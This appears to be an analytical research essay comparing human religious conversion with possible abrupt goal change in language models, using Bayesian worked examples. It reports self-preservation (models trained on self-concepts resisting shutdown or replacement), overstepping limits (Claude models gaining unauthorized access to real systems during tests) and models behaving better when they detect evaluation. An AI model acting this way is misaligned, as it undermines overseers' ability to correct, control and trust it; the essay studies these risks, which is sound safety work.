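A person who converts is the same human being before and after, but it is much less clear what the convert would be with a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the philosophical candidates for what has a language model's mind, if it has one. The model itself, defined by its design and parameters, is a poor candidate because it takes part in many conversations at once and behaves very differently in them. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive messages in one conversation while each works on many others. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, though they also take seriously the idea that a mind belongs to a persona.

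The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through even one conversation, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also carries forward internal information from earlier words. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, processing the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens. This gives an instance some internal continuity during a conversation. But *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the underlying model keeps no state of its own between uses, so any longer-lasting identity depends on outside records.

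A human convert both undergoes the change and tells others about it. In a neural network, training changes the parameters, but only an instance of the model can describe the change, and that instance did not exist until training was over.

A model's concept of itself can still affect its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned versions of five open models on different answers to what "I" refers to: the model's parameters, the running process, the whole family of models, the model's goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short exchanges that defined the self and specified when it would end, and used another model to check that none of the exchanges expressed a wish, value or intention.

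The models were then given decisions to make. In one, a maintainer proposed ending one thing, such as the parameters or the current goal, and leaving everything else unchanged. In others, the models were asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was "me", whether to approve making a copy of themselves, and how to train a more capable successor.

| What "I" refers to | Increase in rejecting its loss (percentage points) | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Approves copying itself | Trains successor as its continuation |
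|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | Under 1% | 15% | 4% |
| Parameters | 45 | 70% | 53% | 11% |
| Running process | 52 | 0% | 24% | 10% |
| Model family | 27 | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Goal | 8 | 80% | 43% | 44% |
| Preferences | 24 | 83% | 45% | 43% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the training made the models more willing to give up something they did not identify with, so it did not make them resist all change. Models that identified with their parameters usually objected to losing them, but they accepted being shut down 74% of the time if an identical deployment would take over, and 18% of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. The untrained models almost always had the successor follow the human operator, while models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time.

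This is the clearest evidence that a self-description can affect behavior, because the training text did not mention any of these choices. It is weaker evidence of a new goal. Characters in human writing generally prefer not to end, so if the persona selection model is right, telling a network what would count as the Assistant's end may be enough to make it apply that existing preference to something new. The version that identifies with its goal is the closest to a convert, and it became only slightly more likely to reject having that goal replaced. Hao and Ho did not test whether it pursued the goal any harder.

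The decisions were also hypothetical, with labeled options and no tools. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and did not test whether the effects would persist after further training.

### No past to lose

A model ordinarily has no access to its earlier checkpoints unless someone gives it the records. It has no friends who remember how it used to be, and it has not spent years on a cause it would now have to call a mistake. It can learn about its past from notes left by earlier agents or from articles about its predecessors in its training text, but that is closer to reading a biography than to remembering.

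None of these experiments included biographical reconstruction in the full sense. Researchers could try it by training one copy of a model on accurate accounts of how its earlier checkpoint behaved and a new account of why that behavior was wrong. A second copy would get the same facts without the judgment. If the first copy then needed many more examples than the second to change back, the retelling would have helped to entrench the change.

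A change in a model may be easier to reverse because the model has no remembered past. Someone who leaves a movement may have to explain the lost years to relatives and face the people they recruited, which a retrained model does not have to do. This fits the finding that a few hundred harmless examples can quickly suppress emergent misalignment. But a change can also last without a remembered past. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the aligned examples survived more than two million post-training conversations.

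A remembered past also keeps people from converting in the first place. The student who left Miss Lee's group, for example, had a wife to consider. A model has no marriage or reputation at stake when training begins to push it toward new goals. The lack of a past could make a change of goals both easier to start and easier to undo, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Self-descriptions can also change much faster in models than in people. The Divine Precepts could spend months winning over one recruit. Hao and Ho changed a model's self-description with 1,200 short exchanges, and if a developer deployed such a model, the change would affect every conversation started afterwards. People who join a movement still meet outsiders who remember what they were like before, but if the developer withdrew the old version of the model, no copy would remain to contradict the new self-description.

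Deliberate rewriting of this kind would not be equivalent to conversion, but ordinary writing about AI could have a similar effect unintentionally. Removing most of this writing from pretraining made Tice and colleagues' base models choose misaligned actions less often, although the filter removed so much material that fear of AI may not explain the whole difference. But the writing was spread throughout pretraining, so its influence is poor evidence that a model's identity could change suddenly.

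## How far the human record should move an estimate

The human record bears mainly on whether abrupt goal formation is possible in a neural network. It gives no usable estimate of how often this happens in training runs. It does suggest some conditions for conversion, such as close ties to believers, but their counterparts in training are weak or untested.

If the human record is evidence only that networks can reorganize their goals abruptly, and not of how often they do, it can move an estimate only so far. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that they can, and a 10% chance that it happens in any one training run if they can. Your estimate for one run is then 5%. If the human record convinced you completely that it is possible, your estimate would rise to 10%, and it could go higher only if you also learned something about frequency. If you had started out 80% sure that it was possible,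 with the same 5% estimate for one run, your estimate could rise only to 6.25%.

### A worked example

The calculation uses Bayes' rule again:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The hypothesis is that a network's goals will reorganize abruptly during a given training run, without the developers intending it. The evidence is that some people reorganize their lives around one goal within weeks or months. This evidence may be irrelevant to networks, so the calculation must also include a probability, *r*, that whatever makes sudden conversion possible in people would also operate in training.

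The numbers that follow are illustrative, and no study supplies them. The prior probability is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If people are relevant, the human record has a probability of 0.9 when the hypothesis is true and 0.3 when it is false. If people are irrelevant, the probability is 0.5 either way, so the record favors neither side. The likelihood ratio is therefore

[0.9*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)] ÷ [0.3*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)].

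When *r* is 0.3, the top line is 0.62 and the bottom line is 0.44, which gives a ratio of about 1.41. The odds rise from 0.053 to 0.074, and the probability from 5% to 6.9%.

| Probability that people are relevant (*r*) | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after counting the human record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 5.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.41 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 8.4% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 13.6% |

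With these inputs, learning that sudden converts exist lowers the probability that people are relevant from 30% to about 22%, because such converts are less likely to exist if people are relevant (33%) than if they are irrelevant (50%). Averaging the two extreme answers with the original weights, 30% on 13.6% and 70% on 5%, therefore gives an estimate that is too high, 7.6%.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest as they were, with *r* at 0.3. The starting result is 6.9%.

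| Input | Values tried | Resulting estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1% and 20% | 1.4% and 26% |
| Relevance, *r* | 0.1 and 1 | 5.6% and 13.6% |
| Probability of the record if people are relevant and the hypothesis is true | 0.6 and 1 | 6.0% and 7.2% |
| Probability of the record if people are relevant and the hypothesis is false | 0.8 and 0.1 | 5.2% and 7.9% |
| Probability of the record if people are irrelevant | 0.9 and 0.1 | 6.2% and 10.1% |

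The prior affects the estimate most. Two people who start at 1% and 20% will still disagree almost as much after reading everything about converts, so they would do better to discuss why their priors differ. Relevance (*r*) matters second most, and a low *r* also limits how far better research on people could move the estimate. Suppose that, whenever people are relevant, the record would be certain if the hypothesis were true and impossible if it were false. Even then, the estimate could not exceed 6.0% with *r* at 0.1 or 8.9% with *r* at 0.3.

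To justify a high *r*, researchers would need to find something that makes people more likely to convert and show that its counterpart in training makes networks more likely to change goals suddenly. Nobody has done this. If people who care a great deal about consistency were found to convert more often, for instance, researchers could strengthen the pressure towards simple solutions in training and see whether a model's separate dispositions merged into one goal.

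A low *r* makes sense if conversion depends on an innate desire for approval that networks lack, or if models only imitate the converts they have read about. The experiments on groups also favor a low value, since conformity among agents has so far shifted whole populations without lastingly changing individual agents. A value between 0.1 and 0.3 seems easier to defend than one near 1, but that is a judgment, and a reader convinced by Ngo's account of value systematization could reasonably go higher.

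### The people who went home

Memoirs and case studies of converts leave out the people who encountered the same movement and lost interest. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, counted them when she studied the British branch of the Unification Church in the late 1970s. Lofland and Stark had observed the same movement in America in its early years. BRIN, a catalogue of British statistics on religion, lists her samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended the church's workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

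*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, about 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, similarly reports that 90% of those attending did not join, and most of those who joined left within two years.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone, drawing on the same book in 2006, wrote that under 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were still full-time members after one year. His first figure is looser than 10% but compatible with it, and his second is close to the 4% a year later. He also noted that fewer than 1 in 200 people who ever visited one of the church's centres were still in the movement two years afterwards.

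According to Sexton, recruiters at the workshops never left a guest alone, showered guests with affection and gave them little time to reflect. The workshops offered a concentrated version of bonds and intensive contact, the two conditions that Greil and Rudy considered indispensable, yet 96% of the volunteers were not full-time members two years later. The figures show that exposure usually fails to convert people. They don't show that contact is unimportant, because the workshops lasted only two days, while some of Lofland and Stark's converts had months of contact.

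Even the 4% is not a rate of sudden conversion. Some full-time members may have converted gradually, and others may have joined without much change in their goals. Among American members, 18% admitted that they had not realized whose church they were joining until afterward. The 4% also does not apply to people in general, since everyone at a workshop had chosen to go.

Barker's comparison groups are more useful for studying the conditions under which people convert. She asked members, people who nearly joined and people with no connection to the church what their ideals in life had been when the church approached the members. The answer that best distinguished the groups was that their ideal was "something" but they did not know what, and members chose it most often. People may be easier to recruit when they want a purpose and have not found one. However, members were recalling a time before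 they joined, and converts tend to describe their earlier lives as missing something, so conversion may have shaped their answers.

It is a mistake to use vivid memoirs to estimate how often people convert. Someone who read only the accounts of the 40 who stayed would think that a weekend with the church changed nearly everyone.

People make the same mistake with models, and the choice of comparison group can change the answer greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, a rate of roughly 1 in 120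 million.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, gives a very different rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Much of the difference comes from the opportunity to take such actions, since only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts contained signs of internet access that made Anthropic look further.

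Neither number measures the rate of goal reorganization. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and a model could have both dispositions without having an overriding goal. All 43 runs also used the same trained model, so they are evidence of how that model behaves but provide only one example of what training can produce.

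### Using the same evidence twice

The 5% in the worked example is meant to be the estimate of someone who has not yet considered converts, and few people are in that position. If you first got the idea of sudden goal change in a network from stories about zealots, your prior already accounts for converts, and multiplying by 1.41 counts them twice. Your estimate should stay at 5%. Taking the converts out would lower the prior to about 3.6%, and putting them back in would return it to 5%.

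A reader who got their prior from Ngo has already relied indirectly on his human examples. Writing down what the prior is based on before turning to the human evidence helps avoid counting those examples twice.

Treating each convert as fresh evidence also overcounts. All converts bear on the same uncertain link between people and networks, and if that link does not exist, no number of them is informative about networks. The tenth convert therefore adds almost nothing to the first nine. Counting ten converts as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.41, would wrongly raise the estimate from 5% to 62%.

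A chatbot that announces it has found its true purpose, and describes the empty existence it led before, may only be imitating human conversion stories. If so, counting both its account and those stories as evidence would again use the human record twice, because the account would not be direct evidence from a network.

### When a human cause is missing

The opposite error is to conclude that networks are safe from sudden goal change because they lack something that converts have. A network has no lonely adolescence and no new friends who would be hurt if it left. If sudden conversion in people depends on such things, the human record is irrelevant to networks and *r* is zero. The estimate in the worked example then stays at 5% rather than falling to zero, because evidence about a human cause can't rule out causes that only networks have.

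The estimate should fall somewhat if part of the prior depended on the human cause. Suppose that, in a prior of 5%, 2 percentage points came from the possibility that networks would reorganize as people do, and 3 from other routes. Ruling out the human route would leave about 3%. The other routes might include pressure towards simple solutions or a very varied set of training tasks. Hacker-Opus, for example, came to pursue high scores without any community of other cheats.

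Finding that a neural network lacks a cause of human conversion would be much more reassuring if researchers could show that every learner needs that cause to change goals suddenly, but they have not even shown that every person needs it to convert.

### The weight of direct evidence

Evidence from models doesn't raise the question of whether humans are a good guide to neural networks, so even a mediocre test can outweigh the human record. Suppose an audit looks for a new overriding goal in a finished model and gives a false alarm for 10% of models that have none. How much a clean result should change the estimate depends on the share of real cases the audit would catch. These numbers are again illustrative, and the prior is still 5%.

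| Share of real cases the audit would catch | Estimate after a clean audit | Estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 24% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 33% |

With *r* at 0.3, the human record multiplies the odds by 1.41. A clean audit would more than cancel that increase if the audit caught at least 37% of real cases, but not if it caught only 20%. Whether the odds end up higher or lower after a clean audit therefore depends on how sensitive current audits are.

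The best recent assessment is not encouraging on this point. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training.

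The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so it can't replace testing the models.

A low risk of catastrophe also doesn't imply a low probability that a model has acquired an unwanted goal. METR's conclusion would still hold if a model had such a goal but too little ability to do much about it. The review therefore supports the view that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but only slightly supports the view that none of them has undergone a goal reorganization.

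METR had raised similar doubts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk was very low but warned that misaligned reasoning might go unnoticed in the tests. In its review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

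Anthropic's argument relies partly on experience with earlier models. If models trained in similar ways showed no severe and pervasive misalignment, the next one probably won't either. This is reasonable when change is gradual, but an abrupt goal reorganization would break the pattern. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

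Anthropic had also looked for goals directly, and its February *Risk Report* (2026) reports finding no dangerous coherent misaligned goals. How far that should lower an estimate depends on how often the search would catch such a goal if one existed, and nobody knows that rate for goals that arise by accident. Researchers can measure it on models they have deliberately misaligned, but Anthropic found the misbehavior of those models easy to spot, and an accidental goal might be subtler.

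Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. She adds that companies' training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If so, ten clean results from similar benchmarks, like ten converts, would be little better evidence than one, because they would not be independent.

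Developers also have few independent training runs to learn from. If a perfect test found no reorganization in 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10% per run, because a rate that high would produce no cases in 30 runs about 5% of the time. If the test caught only half of the real cases, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

### What successive checkpoints could reveal

To find out whether a goal appeared during training and how long it took, researchers would need to run the same tests on every checkpoint and decide beforehand what would count as a change.

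| What to test | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Links between behaviors | Cheating and flattery begin to change together when the way to get a high score changes | Training away one leaves the other as it was |
| Obstacles | The model finds new means, even in settings unlike its training | It gives up when its usual method fails |
| Cost | It forgoes reward to get some other outcome it seems to want | It drops that outcome whenever something else pays better |
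| Setting | The same aim appears across tasks, languages and assigned roles | The aim appears only with a particular cue |
| Timing | Closely spaced checkpoints show the links forming within a small share of training | More frequent tests reveal a steady increase |
| Retraining | The model tries to avoid retraining, without a prompt that invites it to play a villain | It accepts retraining and the behavior disappears in every setting tested |
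| Repetition | The change recurs in runs with different random starting points | It appears once and never again |

Links between behaviors, such as cheating and flattery, are weak evidence of a goal unless they survive a change of role, because a persona shift could also produce them. Persistence through unfamiliar obstacles is stronger evidence. Easy retraining counts only slightly against a goal, and repetition is mostly evidence of how often the change happens.

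Suppose a model is four times as likely to find new means around an obstacle if it has undergone an abrupt reorganization as if it has not. Observing this behavior would raise the estimate from 5% to 17%. A second, independent observation of the same strength, such as a willingness to forgo reward, would raise it to 46%. The human record raises the original 5% estimate only to 13.6%, even with *r* at 1.

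The timing test needs particular care because the other observations could all be true of a goal that formed slowly, as Hacker-Opus's may have. Researchers could also misread the timing if a model learned partway through training to tell when it was being watched. Its behavior in tests could then improve abruptly without any change in its goals, or its goals could change without affecting that behavior. Researchers would have to measure at every checkpoint how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and give less weight to good behavior as that ability grows.
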